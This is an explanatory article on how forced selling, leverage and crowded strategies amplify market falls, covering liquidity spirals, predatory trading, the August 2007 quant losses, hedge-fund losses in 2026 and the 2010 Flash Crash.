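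Speculators who already own the asset also lose money as it falls, which leaves them with less capital to meet the higher margins. Brunnermeier and Pedersen write the effect of a $1 loss on the price as

1 / (*u* − *v*) = 1/*u* + *v*/*u*² + *v*²/*u*³ + …

Here 1/*u* is the direct effect, and *v* measures how much a price fall adds to margins and losses. Each term is one more round of selling, as in the worked example. If *u* is 1 and rising margins alone contribute 0.3 to *v*, they increase the effect of the loss by 43%. Losses on existing holdings would also increase it by 43% if they alone contributed 0.3. Together, the two increase it by 150%, far more than the 86% obtained by adding the separate increases.

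Some direct evidence supports the model's main components. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission's finding that 13 specialist firms, the New York Stock Exchange's designated market makers, had no buying power left at the end of the crash of October 19, 1987. One New York bank also raised its margins for certain borrowers from 20% to 25%.

*Price-mediated contagion with endogenous market liquidity* (2023) uses a simulation to estimate how much such distress adds to forced selling. In one network of 50 banks, a severe shock caused five to default when liquidity was fixed. When the shock also hurt market makers and so reduced liquidity, seven defaulted. The worked example keeps impact at 0.05% per $100 million, so in this respect it understates the danger.

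### Trading against a fund that must sell

Other traders may learn that a fund has to sell and try to profit from it. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) illustrates this with two large traders who each hold eight shares and can each hold at most ten. The price is $100 plus $1 for every share they hold between them, so it starts at $116. One trader gets into difficulty and must sell everything, and the other knows it.

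If the healthy trader waited, the price would fall to $108. The trader could then buy two more shares, which would bring the price to $110. But it earns more by selling its eight shares at the same time as the distressed trader, which drives the price down to $100, and then buying ten shares while the price recovers to $110.

The distressed trader receives an average of $108 per share instead of $112, or $32 less for eight shares. The predator gains that $32. Continuing to sell below the eventual price of $110 is still profitable for the predator, because it sells its last share for about $101 and can buy it back for about $100.50.

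In this example, the price falls by $2 for each share the distressed trader sells, twice the normal impact. Brunnermeier and Pedersen conclude that traders who estimate their costs from ordinary trading may underestimate the cost of selling in an emergency. Predators can also cause the emergency by pushing the price down until another trader's losses force it to sell.

Evidence that traders do this is limited compared with the theory. Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe much of their evidence as anecdotal, including press reports that banks traded against the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998. They also cite Cai's finding that floor traders in Chicago exploited their knowledge of that fund's short positions in Treasury bond futures. *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009) compares its model's price path with the returns of a stock strategy in August 2007, but prices would have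 fallen and recovered in much the same way if every seller had been forced to sell.

### When reactions steady the price

Competition among predators makes predation less harmful. Brunnermeier and Pedersen vary the number of traders while keeping their total holdings and capacity fixed and a third of them in distress. With two predators, the price falls $3.33 below the level where it later settles. With 18, it falls only about 26 cents below that level, because each wants to buy back before the others do. More rivals reduce the profit from a known signal, but they can protect a fund that needs to sell.

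Predation stops when the healthy traders have enough spare capacity. With three traders, one of them in distress, this happens if each starts with less than half of the shares it can hold. The two healthy traders then compete to buy immediately, and the price rises even while the distressed trader is selling.

Slower investors can also stop a forced-selling spiral. In the worked example, the linear formula puts no limit on the spiral once net sales exceed $2 billion for each 1% fall, and 30 funds sell $2.1 billion. Suppose pension funds and other long-term investors think the fall is temporary and buy $600 million for each 1%. Net sales drop to $1.5 billion, and the 1% shock grows to 4% and stops. These investors need cash and must buy before the funds finish selling. If they think the fall reflects bad news, they may not buy at all.

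Lenders can help too. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's margin model, a lender that knows a low price is temporary can reduce the margin it requires, because the expected recovery makes the loan safer. If speculators have so much capital that they are in no danger of reaching their limits, small losses don't affect the price.

Farmer and others have borrowed ideas from ecology to study how trading strategies offset one another. They treat each strategy as a species and the money invested in it as its population. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) simulates a market for one stock and one bond with three types of trader. Value investors buy when the stock looks cheap relative to its dividends, trend followers buy after it has risen, and noise traders trade largely at random.

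Each strategy's average return fell as its own share of the market's wealth grew. Near the point where all three earned the same return, this effect was nearly twice as strong for trend followers as for value investors, and over 20 times as strong as for noise traders. But each strategy earned more when either of the other two grew, because one strategy's growth created mispricing that the others could exploit.

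These relationships depended on the mix of strategies. When value investors held 55% of the wealth, growth in trend following reduced value investors' returns, while trend followers still gained from growth in value investing. In ecological terms, trend followers had become predators of value investors. A strategy's backtest therefore reflects the mix of traders at the time, and even an accurate measurement of how the strategy interacts with others may become inaccurate as that mix changes.

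The mix also affected volatility, which rose with the wealth of trend followers and fell with the wealth of value investors. Over 200 simulated years, the wealth of the three groups explained 79% of the variation in volatility. The most volatile periods came when value investors had just lost much of their wealth while trend followers were still rich. A strategy that usually steadies prices can therefore fail to do so if its users run out of capital. Value investors had a leverage limit of 8 in this model, compared with 1 for the others, so borrowing probably contributed to their sudden losses.

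Competition is slow to correct such imbalances, because investors can't easily tell skill from luck. Scholl and colleagues calculate that investors would need about 400 years of returns to confirm, at two standard errors, that one strategy's annual Sharpe ratio is 0.1 higher than another's. Money therefore moves between strategies largely by chance, and the simulated market often strayed far from the balanced mix.

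### Who holds what, and with how much borrowing

The mathematics in these papers shows what follows from a set of trading rules. For example, it proves that a group of funds can severely amplify a shock even if each fund's own calculations are correct. It cannot show how many real funds follow such rules or how often they will have to sell at the same time.

The results are very sensitive to those facts. With 20 funds of $1 billion each, a 1% shock grows under the linear formula to 2% if the funds' leverage is 6, 3.3% if it is 8, and 10% if it is 10. An investor who knew the funds' strategies but not their borrowing could misjudge the resulting shock by a factor of five. The overlap between the funds' holdings matters just as much. If the 30 funds in the example were split evenly among three unrelated assets, a 1% fall in one asset would grow to only about 1.5%.

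Scholl and colleagues note that studying a real market's ecology requires records of who traded with whom, which most researchers cannot get. Regulators potentially have access to every participant's balance sheet and could track the mix of strategies directly. Publishing that information would be risky because it could show predatory traders which funds are in trouble and what they own. Brunnermeier and Pedersen treat this risk as an argument against very strict disclosure rules.

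Cont and Wagalath work backwards from prices to estimate how much forced selling in each asset would account for a sudden rise in the volatility and correlation of returns. They apply their method to the hedge-fund losses of August 2007 and to the selling that followed the failure of Lehman Brothers in 2008. But the estimate depends on their assumptions about normal correlations and price impact, and it is available only after the sales have moved prices.

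## Losses in crowded strategies, 2007 to 2026

In August 2007, several of the most successful quantitative hedge funds had losses that were practically impossible according to their risk models. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". The losses began on days when the US stock market was rising, and much of the damage reversed by the end of the week. Forced selling by funds with similar holdings could produce that pattern. But the funds have not published their trades, so researchers have had to infer what probably happened from prices and trading volumes.

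### A simulated fund as a detector

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple long-short strategy. Each day it buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. With *N* stocks, its position in each one is

position = −(1/*N*) × (stock's return yesterday − average return yesterday)

A stock that beat the average by 4% therefore gets a short position twice as large as one that beat it by 2%. The long and short positions are equal in total, so a rise or fall in the whole market has little effect on the result.

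The strategy makes money when the previous day's price movements partly reverse. Prices often recover after a hurried sale, which rewards whoever bought the shares, so the strategy in effect acts as a market maker. It loses money when prices keep moving in the same direction, which can happen if a large fund takes several days to sell its portfolio. If the fund's selling lowers a stock's price on Monday, the strategy buys the stock on Tuesday and loses money as further selling lowers the price again.

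This simulation is itself a backtest on recorded prices, and it ignores trading costs. Earning its average return of 1.38% a day in 1995 would have required trading about 4,800 stocks every day, which Khandani and Lo say was not feasible. But they used the strategy to detect other funds' selling, and recorded prices suit that purpose because they include the effects of other funds' orders.

### Falling returns and rising leverage

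The strategy's average return fell to 0.57% a day in 1998 and 0.15% in 2006. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline partly to more competition, better trading technology and calmer markets. Meanwhile, the average long-short stock fund in a large hedge-fund database grew from $62 million in January 1994 to $229 million in July 2007.

A fund whose strategy earns less can keep up its returns by borrowing more. Khandani and Lo define leverage as the sum of a fund's long and short positions divided by its capital. A fund with $100 million on each side and $100 million of capital has leverage of 2:1, which is their base case. If it has only $25 million of capital, its leverage is 8:1, and its gains and losses are four times as large relative to that capital. To earn the 1998 return in a later year, the strategy needed leverage of

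2 × (average return in 1998) / (average return in the later year)

The last column of the table multiplies the strategy's volatility by the same factor as its return.

| Year | Average daily return at 2:1 | Daily volatility at 2:1 | Leverage needed to match 1998 return | Daily volatility at that leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.57% | 0.84% | 2.0 | 0.84% |
| 2002 | 0.45% | 0.98% | 2.5 | 1.2% |
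| 2004 | 0.37% | 0.53% | 3.0 | 0.8% |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 0.52% | 7.8 | 2.0% |

In 2004, a fund with 3:1 leverage could have matched the 1998 return with no more volatility than in 1998, so the extra borrowing would have looked harmless. By 2006, matching that return took nearly 8:1 leverage and more than twice the volatility.

Khandani and Lo calculated these figures from the strategy's returns, without records of how much particular funds had borrowed. They later wrote that leverage between 4:1 and 10:1 was quite common among such funds.

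The funds' own trading may also have made this leverage look safer than it was. Funds that buy falling stocks and sell rising ones dampen price movements, which lowers the volatility in the historical data. Khandani and Lo point out that managers use the resulting low volatility estimates to justify more leverage. The estimates are reliable only while the funds keep trading this way, which the funds may stop doing after a large loss.

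### The week of August 6

The table shows the strategy's daily returns during the week of the losses. For the version with borrowing, Khandani and Lo used 8:1 leverage, roughly what the strategy needed in 2006.

| Day | Strategy at 2:1 | Strategy at 8:1 | S&P 500 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, August 6 | 0.50% | 2.01% | 2.42% |
| Tuesday, August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | 0.62% |
| Wednesday, August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | 1.44% |
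| Thursday, August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday, August 10 | 5.92% | 23.67% | 0.04% |

From Tuesday to Thursday the strategy lost 6.85% at 2:1 leverage. That was 7.6 standard deviations for a three-day period, based on its 2006 returns. Real funds had losses similar in scale to those of the more highly leveraged version. According to press reports that Khandani and Lo cite, one Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by August 8, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week.

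A fund's result for the week depended heavily on whether it kept its positions. Suppose a fund starts with $25 million of capital and $100 million each in long and short positions. By Thursday evening it has lost $6.35 million, and its leverage has risen from 8:1 to almost 11:1. If its lenders let it keep all its positions, it makes $5.92 million on Friday and ends the week down 1.7%. If it halves its positions on Thursday evening, it ends the week down about 14%, and if it closes them all, it ends down 25%. Khandani and Lo think many managers did reduce their positions before Friday, either by choice or because they had reached their lenders' limits.

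The fund would not have foreseen this from a backtest of the strategy up to 2006. The losses did not necessarily mean that the funds' reasons for choosing their stocks were wrong. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy that buys stocks with odd identification numbers and shorts those with even numbers. If one large fund has to liquidate that portfolio quickly, every other fund using the strategy will lose money, regardless of how the strategy normally performs.

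### When the selling happened

In a second paper with the same main title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of about 805 million trades in 1,500 US stocks and simulated five portfolios of the kind quantitative funds were likely to hold. Three bought stocks that were cheap relative to the company's book value, earnings or cash flow, and two bought stocks whose price or earnings had been rising. Each also sold short the stocks at the opposite extreme.

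The paper also tested a faster version of the first strategy, which bought the worst performers of the previous five minutes and sold short the best. Like the daily version, it normally made a small profit and lost money during sustained selling.

| Date in August 2007 | Average return per five-minute trade (basis points) | What Khandani and Lo infer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | Brief selling from 10:45 to 11:30 |
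| 6 | −1.3 | Sustained selling from the open until 13:00 |
| 7 | −1.1 | Further selling |
| 8 | −18.7 | Market makers begin to withdraw |
| 9 | −9.8 | Losses continue with fewer market makers |
| 10 | −4.4 | Selling ends and new buyers arrive |
| 14 | 5.4 | Normal conditions return |

The selling on August 1 hardly shows in the average for all stocks. Khandani and Lo identified it from a sudden change in the five portfolios, when two of the three cheap-stock portfolios fell and the other three portfolios gained a little. They read the start and end times off charts of simulated portfolio values, so 10:45 is when prices began to behave unusually, and no record shows that a particular fund started selling then.

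On August 6, the five-minute strategy lost money on the stocks at the extremes of all five portfolios, with the heaviest losses in the financial sector. On August 8, it lost money in every group of stocks the paper examined, whether sorted by size, industry or portfolio. The five-minute strategy also lost money on August 10, when the daily strategy had its large gain, probably because prices moved steadily back towards their earlier levels for much of that day.

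Traders who bought during the selling earned large returns, but only if they could hold their positions through early losses. At 2:1 leverage, positions that the daily version of the strategy opened at the close on August 8 lost 4.0% the next day but were up 8.2% after five days. At 8:1, the first day's loss would have been 16%, enough to make some lenders demand more collateral.

### What they observed and what they inferred

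Khandani and Lo observed prices and trading volumes, and had strong evidence that trading was concentrated in the stocks that quantitative funds favoured. Before July 2007, a stock's ranking on the five measures always explained less than 5% of the daily differences in turnover between stocks, after smoothing over five days. In early August it explained more than 10%. Turnover does not identify the traders, but the increase is what we would expect if funds were selling portfolios built on those measures.

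The pattern of losses by company size also fits this explanation. Over the three days, the daily strategy lost 8% to 9% in several groups of medium-sized companies and 3.5% in the largest tenth, but gained 2.5% in the smallest tenth. Khandani and Lo argue that funds had the most reason to trade medium-sized companies, because the largest stocks offered too little profit and the smallest were too hard to trade in bulk.

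Khandani and Lo infer from this that one or more large portfolios were being liquidated. Their first paper suggests that a fund or bank trading desk with losses on mortgages may have sold its shares because those were easiest to sell. But several managers might have independently decided to reduce their borrowing, without realizing how many others held the same stocks. The price data fit both explanations, and Khandani and Lo had no access to trading histories or to the records of prime brokers, the banks that lend to hedge funds and process their trades. In either case, the strategies failed because of other traders' actions, though a fund that was selling would also have lost money from the effect of its own trades on prices.

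The evidence that market makers withdrew is weaker than the evidence of selling. Khandani and Lo reason that trading in the favoured stocks was not much heavier on August 8 and 9 than earlier in the week, except in the price-momentum portfolio, so something else must have made the losses worse. Hedge funds that acted as market makers had no obligation to continue, and they had just lost money for two days. However, the paper's direct estimate of price impact jumped on August 10, two days after the supposed withdrawal began, although it had been elevated since late July. More sellers may instead have arrived on August 8 with portfolios that the five measures describe poorly.

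In their first paper, Khandani and Lo wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. They took this back in their second paper, saying that even the funds involved may not have known what others were doing. This is plausible, because funds can't see one another's sales.

### Comparing 2007 with 1998

To check whether any financial crisis would have hurt the strategy, Khandani and Lo simulated it over August and September 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. On August 21, when that fund lost $550 million, the simulated strategy gained 1.04%. They conclude that trouble in the bond market spread to long-short stock funds in 2007 but not in 1998. They suggest that in 1998 fewer firms traded in both markets, less money was in these stock strategies, and the funds used less leverage.

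Their daily figures do not clearly support this conclusion. The strategy lost 1.62% on August 31, 1998, and gained 6.59% the next day, a larger rebound than the one in August 2007. An ordinary market swing may have caused this, because the US stock market fell sharply on August 31 and partly recovered the next day. The stocks that fell most on August 31 probably included many that rise and fall more than the market, so buying them would have made money when the market recovered.

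A rebound alone is therefore not enough to show that selling was forced. The stronger evidence in 2007 is that the strategy lost money for two days while the market rose, then recovered on a day when the S&P 500 hardly moved. Bad news about credit might explain why the shares of cheap, financially weak companies drifted down in July, but it doesn't easily explain why the momentum portfolios also fell sharply on August 8 and 9, or why all five portfolios were back within 2% of their August 8 opening values by the close on August 13.

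### Losses in 2026

Evidence about more recent losses comes partly from prime brokers, which can see their clients' positions. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026), an article on the industry site HedgeCo.Net that draws on Reuters reports, gives figures from Goldman Sachs for three types of fund:

- fundamental long-short funds, where people pick stocks by studying companies
- systematic long-short funds, which use computer models
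- multi-strategy funds, which divide their money among many teams, some of them quantitative

*Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) reports that there was no day from the Covid pandemic through the end of 2025 on which all three types of fund lost more than 0.8%. In 2026 this happened on February 4, July 28 and October 15. Many of these funds are not algorithmic, so the figures are evidence about crowding among hedge funds in general and only partly about trading programs.

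A fourth such day came a week later, on October 22. Fundamental funds lost 1.4%, systematic funds 1.3% and multi-strategy funds 1.9%, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer broadest daily losses since Covid as tech stocks tumble*. It was the first day since the pandemic that all three lost more than 1%.

November was worse for the average fund. JPMorgan data in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff* show that it lost more than 3% in the week ending November 20, which brought its return for the month to −4%. But several of the largest multi-strategy firms made money that month, according to Hedgeweek's *Point72, Millennium and Citadel post gains amid November market selloff*.

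Funds were selling some of the same stocks. Goldman's hedge-fund clients were net sellers of a group of about 100 AI-related stocks for five sessions in a row, from October 8 to 14. They were mostly selling shares they already owned, not opening new short positions. In the five sessions through October 15, they also made their largest proportional cut in technology holdings since 2016, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Hedge Fund Clients Make Sharpest Proportional Tech Cut Since 2016* (2026), but technology still made up 23.5% of their net allocation. This is more direct evidence of shared selling than Khandani and Lo had, although it doesn't show how far the selling moved prices.

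### A common shock or shared selling

The simplest alternative explanation is that bad news in 2026 hit stocks that many funds happened to own. The October 15 losses followed a US inflation figure that raised expectations of higher interest rates. On October 22, investors were worried about rising oil prices and whether AI investments would pay off, and the Nasdaq 100 index of large, mostly technology companies fell 2.9%. During the bad week in November, the Nasdaq Composite fell 10% and Nvidia's shares fell 23%.

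Ordinary exposure to technology stocks could account for much of the November loss. A fund that moved 30% as much as the Nasdaq Composite would have lost 3% that week even if no hedge fund had sold any shares. This explanation fits October 22 less well. Multi-strategy funds usually try to hedge against general market movements, yet they lost about two thirds as much as the Nasdaq 100 that day. Hedgeweek also reports that concentrated short positions came under pressure later in the day, which could mean that funds were buying those stocks back to close their positions. However, a fund that is hedged against the whole market can still be heavily exposed to one industry.

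The sequence of returns in 2026 also fits forced selling less well than the one in 2007, because no rebound quickly erased the losses. Asia-focused stock pickers were down 6.8% for the first half of October and 9.3% for the month by October 22. Investors may simply have decided that AI companies were worth less. However, funds were still reducing their positions in late November, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity exposure for fifth week as inflows hit $150bn*, while longer-term investors kept putting money into stocks. Selling that lasts for weeks could delay a rebound, so the lack of a quick one doesn't rule out that the selling contributed to the losses.

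The count of days with simultaneous losses is weak evidence by itself. All three types of fund are more likely to lose over 0.8% on the same day when markets are volatile, even if their positions are no more alike than before. The count also depends on the threshold, which was 0.8% in the October 15 report and 1% in the October 22 report. Analysts who pick a threshold after seeing the losses can usually find one that makes the day look unprecedented, much as a developer can find a good backtest by trying enough rules.

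Bruno Schneller of Erlen Capital Management told Reuters that the October losses exposed how many hedge funds had been trading "the same underlying theme". That is probably right, but similar holdings make funds vulnerable to bad news as well as to one another's selling. The problem is easier to see if we write a fund's return for the day as

return = Σ *h*ⱼ × (*n*ⱼ + *x*ⱼ)

Here *h*ⱼ is the fund's position in stock *j* as a share of its capital, *n*ⱼ is the price change that news would have caused without any selling by hedge funds, and *x*ⱼ is the additional change caused by their selling. Suppose ten funds each have 30% of their capital in technology stocks, which fall by 5%. Each fund loses 1.5% of its capital, whether news caused the whole 5% or news caused 2% and the funds' own sales caused the other 3%. We cannot separate *n* from *x* even with perfect data on returns, because each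 fund's return depends only on their sum.

### Holdings data that would separate them

A researcher who knew what each fund held before the losses could compare similar stocks with different levels of hedge fund ownership. Suppose two chip suppliers have similar businesses, but hedge funds own 25% of one and 5% of the other. If bad news about AI alone caused the losses, both stocks should fall by about the same amount. If the first falls 7% and the second 4%, and the gap closes after the funds stop selling, fund selling probably caused roughly 3 percentage points of the first stock's fall. The true effect could be a little larger, because funds may have sold the second stock too.

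The comparison could mislead if hedge funds prefer stocks that react more strongly to AI news, because the first supplier would then fall further whether or not the funds sold it. The researcher could check how the two stocks responded to earlier AI news when the funds were not selling, and subtract any usual difference.

Short positions offer another test. Funds closing their positions also have to buy back the stocks they have sold short. If, without any good news, these stocks rise more than those of similar companies that few funds have shorted, a common shock would not easily explain the difference. The study would need data on each fund's long and short positions.

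Holdings alone would not settle the question, because a stock that many funds own may fall without any of them selling it. The researcher would also need daily trades, or positions at the start and end of each day, to see whether the funds sold before prices fell and whether their sales were large relative to normal trading. Data on each fund's leverage and lending terms would help show which sales were forced. If heavily indebted funds sold much more than funds that held the same stocks with little debt, borrowing limits would explain the selling better than a shared change of opinion about AI.

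Public data fall well short of what these tests require. Large US investment managers report their stock holdings quarterly, up to 45 days after the quarter ends, and the filings omit short positions. The losses in August 2007 lasted three days, so a quarterly snapshot could miss the selling. Prime brokers have much better data, and a Goldman analysis reported by Hedgeweek in November 2026 covered 1,001 hedge funds with combined positions of $5.1 trillion. But many large funds use several prime brokers, so each broker may see only part of a fund's portfolio, and the published figures are averages across many funds. To run these tests, researchers would need regulators or several prime brokers to combine their daily records fund by fund.

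## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% within a few minutes and then recovered almost as quickly, without any economic news to explain either movement. The Flash Crash is much better documented than the hedge-fund losses of 2007 and 2026 because it began in one futures contract that trades on a single exchange, and regulators could see which accounts were on each side of every trade. The regulators' records show how several automated rules, none of them unusual, combined to leave the market with almost no buyers. Researchers still disagree about what set them off.

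The contract was the E-mini S&P 500, which is worth $50 times the S&P 500 index, or about $55,000 that day. A fund that owns shares can protect itself against a fall by selling E-minis, because it gains on the futures roughly what it loses on the shares.

### Minute by minute

Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the crash in a joint report. Most of the figures below come from an edited version of the report's summary, reprinted in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

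Investors were already worried about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average had fallen about 2.5%. Buy orders in the E-mini's order book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. All times in the table are Eastern.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
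| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency traders and others buy the first contracts; the high-frequency traders build up a net holding of about 3,300 |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of those contracts, and the E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The E-mini falls another 1.7% in 15 seconds |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 buy orders remain in the book, and the exchange halts trading in the E-mini |
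| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| 2:45–3:00 | Some individual shares trade as low as one cent and others as high as $100,000 |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

The Dow was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest but closed only 348 points lower. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) points out that someone who looked only at opening and closing prices would not have known that anything so chaotic had happened.

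### A sales target tied to volume

The fund company, which later reports identified as Waddell & Reed, had set its program to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". This rule is sensible in a normal market because a seller that is always a small part of the trading should have little effect on the price, and the program slows down when trading is quiet.

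There had been only two single-day sales that large in the previous 12 months, one of them by the same company. In that earlier sale, the company combined manual trading with several algorithms that took price and time into account as well as volume, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6.

Volume explains the difference. From May 3 to 5, the E-mini traded about 5,900 contracts a minute on average. At that rate, a program selling 9% of volume would have taken about two hours and 20 minutes to finish. Finishing in 20 minutes required the market to trade more than 800,000 contracts in that time, about seven times the normal rate.

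Some of the extra volume came from high-frequency traders trading with one another. These firms rarely hold more than 3,000 or 4,000 contracts between them, so once they had bought 3,300, they wanted to sell. Too few investors were willing to buy and hold, and the firms began to buy and resell the same contracts among themselves, which the staff compare to passing a hot potato. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holding by only about 200.

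The program counted all of this as volume. For every 100,000 contracts that traders recycled in this way, it was set to sell another 9,000, even if no new buyers wanted to hold them. It therefore sold faster as lasting buyers became harder to find.

A little arithmetic shows when this feedback becomes dangerous. Suppose the market trades *u* contracts a minute for reasons unrelated to the program, and each contract the program sells leads to *m* contracts of trading in total, including the sale itself. The program's sales in minute *t* are then

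*s*ₜ = 0.09 × (*u* + *m* × *s*ₜ₋₁)

If 0.09*m* is less than 1, sales settle at 0.09*u* / (1 − 0.09*m*) per minute. The series has the same form as the one in the forced-selling spiral, with volume in place of losses. The table uses *u* = 6,000, which is close to the value in a normal minute.

| Contracts traded for each one the program sells (*m*) | Program's eventual sales per minute |
|---|---|
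| 1 | 590 |
| 5 | 980 |
| 8 | 1,930 |
| 10 | 5,400 |
| 12 | No limit |

The program's own sales create little feedback, because they raise its selling rate by only about a tenth. Sales grow without limit only if each contract changes hands more than 11 times. Whether that happened depended entirely on the other traders, and the person who chose the 9% setting could not have known how they would respond.

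### How strong is the evidence for the feedback?

Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, called the feedback between the program and the fast traders "pure speculation". The staff had described it without demonstrating it, and Varma wanted to see it reproduced in a simulated market. The complaint is fair, because estimating *m* would require knowing how much trading would have taken place without the program, and no record contains that.

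The published numbers are also hard to reconcile with the 9% target. According to the staff, high-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, over a third of all volume, which implies a total of about 420,000. The program's 9% share of that would have been about 38,000 contracts, yet it sold only about 35,000 in the 13 minutes before the halt. Either the program fell behind its target, or the 140,000 figure counts purchases and sales separately, in which case the true total is about 210,000 and the program's share about 19,000. The second explanation fits the other figures better, but it makes the feedback weaker than the 140,000 figure suggests.

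The final burst of recycled trading came too late to lower the price much. It required the program to make about 2,400 more sales, but the exchange halted trading a second after the burst ended, so the program would have sent most of those orders after the price had reached its low.

Varma's other main objection is less convincing. He argued that the trouble seems to have begun when the program had sold only 3,300 contracts, an unremarkable amount worth about $180 million. But 3,300 was the number that high-frequency traders were holding, and other buyers had taken contracts too. By 2:45, fundamental sellers, the staff's term for traders who were reducing their positions and not just passing contracts on, had sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while fundamental buyers had bought only about 50,000.

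The program's 35,000 sales exceeded the 30,000 gap between those two groups. Subtracting those sales eliminates the gap if everyone else's trades stay the same, but without the program those trades would have been different, since many traders were reacting to the falling price.

The staff's more general conclusion, that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity, depends less on this feedback. At least 27,000 contracts changed hands in the last 15 seconds before the halt, but at the end fewer than 1,050 buy orders were waiting, less than 1% of the buy side's depth that morning. A trader who judged the market by its volume would have wrongly thought it unusually easy to sell.

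A cost formula would not have given much warning either. The program's 75,000 contracts were about 3% of a normal day's volume. For an order of that size, the square-root law predicts a price change of less than 0.3%, assuming a constant of 1 and daily volatility of 1.5%.

### What the account records show

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), a different paper with the same main title, is based on the CFTC's records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to 6, including the accounts on both sides. More than 15,000 accounts traded on the day of the crash. The paper examines how intermediaries, the traders who buy from one person and soon sell to another, behaved when a very large seller arrived.

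Intermediaries in the E-mini have no official title or duty to keep trading, so "The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market" identifies them by their behaviour. An account qualified if it traded at least ten contracts on at least one of the three trading days before the crash, usually ended the day with a position of no more than 5% of what it had traded, and stayed close to that position throughout the day. The paper calls the 16 most active of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest, nearly 200, Market Makers. It did not use data from May 6 to select the accounts, so an intermediary that behaved differently during the crash would still be in the sample.

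High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts net, and Market Makers never more than 1,500. Their combined net inventory stayed below 6,000 contracts, compared with the program's 75,000. Both groups bought as the price fell, but only up to about the same limits as on other days. Other accounts bought most of the contracts that lasting sellers sold and lasting buyers did not take. Kirilenko and colleagues think these accounts were probably buying E-minis and selling shares at the same time.

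They then measured how each group's holdings changed from second to second as the price moved. One tick is a quarter of an index point.

| Change in holdings for each tick the price fell | Outside the crash | While the price was crashing |
|---|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders, same second | Sold 31 contracts | Sold 33 |
| Market Makers, same second | Bought 15 | Bought 1 |
| Market Makers, one second later | Bought 1 | Sold 11 |

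Outside the crash, Market Makers bought as the price fell, which is the textbook behaviour for market makers. During the crash, they almost stopped doing this and began selling a second after the price fell. High Frequency Traders sold as the price fell both on ordinary days and during the crash, with no statistically significant change in their behaviour. These correlations don't show that price changes caused the trading, because trading also affects prices.

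The result for High Frequency Traders, often cited in their defence as a sign that they did not panic or abandon the market, is imprecise. The crash lasted only about 800 seconds, and the 95% interval for the change in the first row runs from about 13 contracts less selling per tick to 15 more. Their response could have become 40% weaker or almost 50% stronger, and the test might not have detected it.

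Even if these firms traded on May 6 exactly as they usually did, the effect was different. Kirilenko and colleagues found that they are good at trading just before the price changes. From May 3 to 5, they accounted for 34% of all selling to waiting buy orders at the best price, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before a price drop and only 15% of the first 100 sold after it. They sold to the last buyers at the old price and left others to sell at the new one. On a normal day, new buy orders soon replace the ones they use up. On May 6 too few new orders arrived, so the same habit could have helped push the price down.

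The paper's support for the regulators' account isn't fully independent, because CFTC and SEC staff had based part of that account on an early version of the same analysis. Several of the paper's authors had also worked for the CFTC. But the finding about limited inventories is a direct count from account records and doesn't depend on the theory of hot-potato trading.

### The five-second halt

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, had a safeguard against price spirals caused by stop orders. Many investors leave stop orders, which are orders to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One stop order can push the price down to the level of the next, triggering that one too. When the exchange's computer detected that waiting stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, it paused trading for five seconds. Traders could send, change and cancel orders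 during the pause, but no orders could execute. The market then reopened with an auction.

The regulators credit the pause with stopping the fall. During those five seconds, some of the selling pressure eased and buyers appeared. The price soon began to rise. Five seconds is a long time for a computer that trades hundreds of times a minute, and it gave human traders a moment to see that E-minis were cheap.

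The program sold about 35,000 contracts while the price was falling before the halt. Under the same instructions, it sold the remaining 40,000 or so afterwards, while the price was rising quickly. Its orders therefore could not have caused the crash without the shortage of buyers.

Aldrich and colleagues doubt that the halt deserves so much credit, because the usual link between the E-mini and the stock market stayed broken even as futures prices recovered. They studied SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500 and so should move in step with the E-mini. Orders for SPY in New Jersey normally responded about 7 or 8 milliseconds after the futures price changed in Chicago, but the researchers found no such response for some eight minutes after the halt. The largest price gaps between the two, of five index points or more, appeared only after 2:46:30 and lasted about three minutes.

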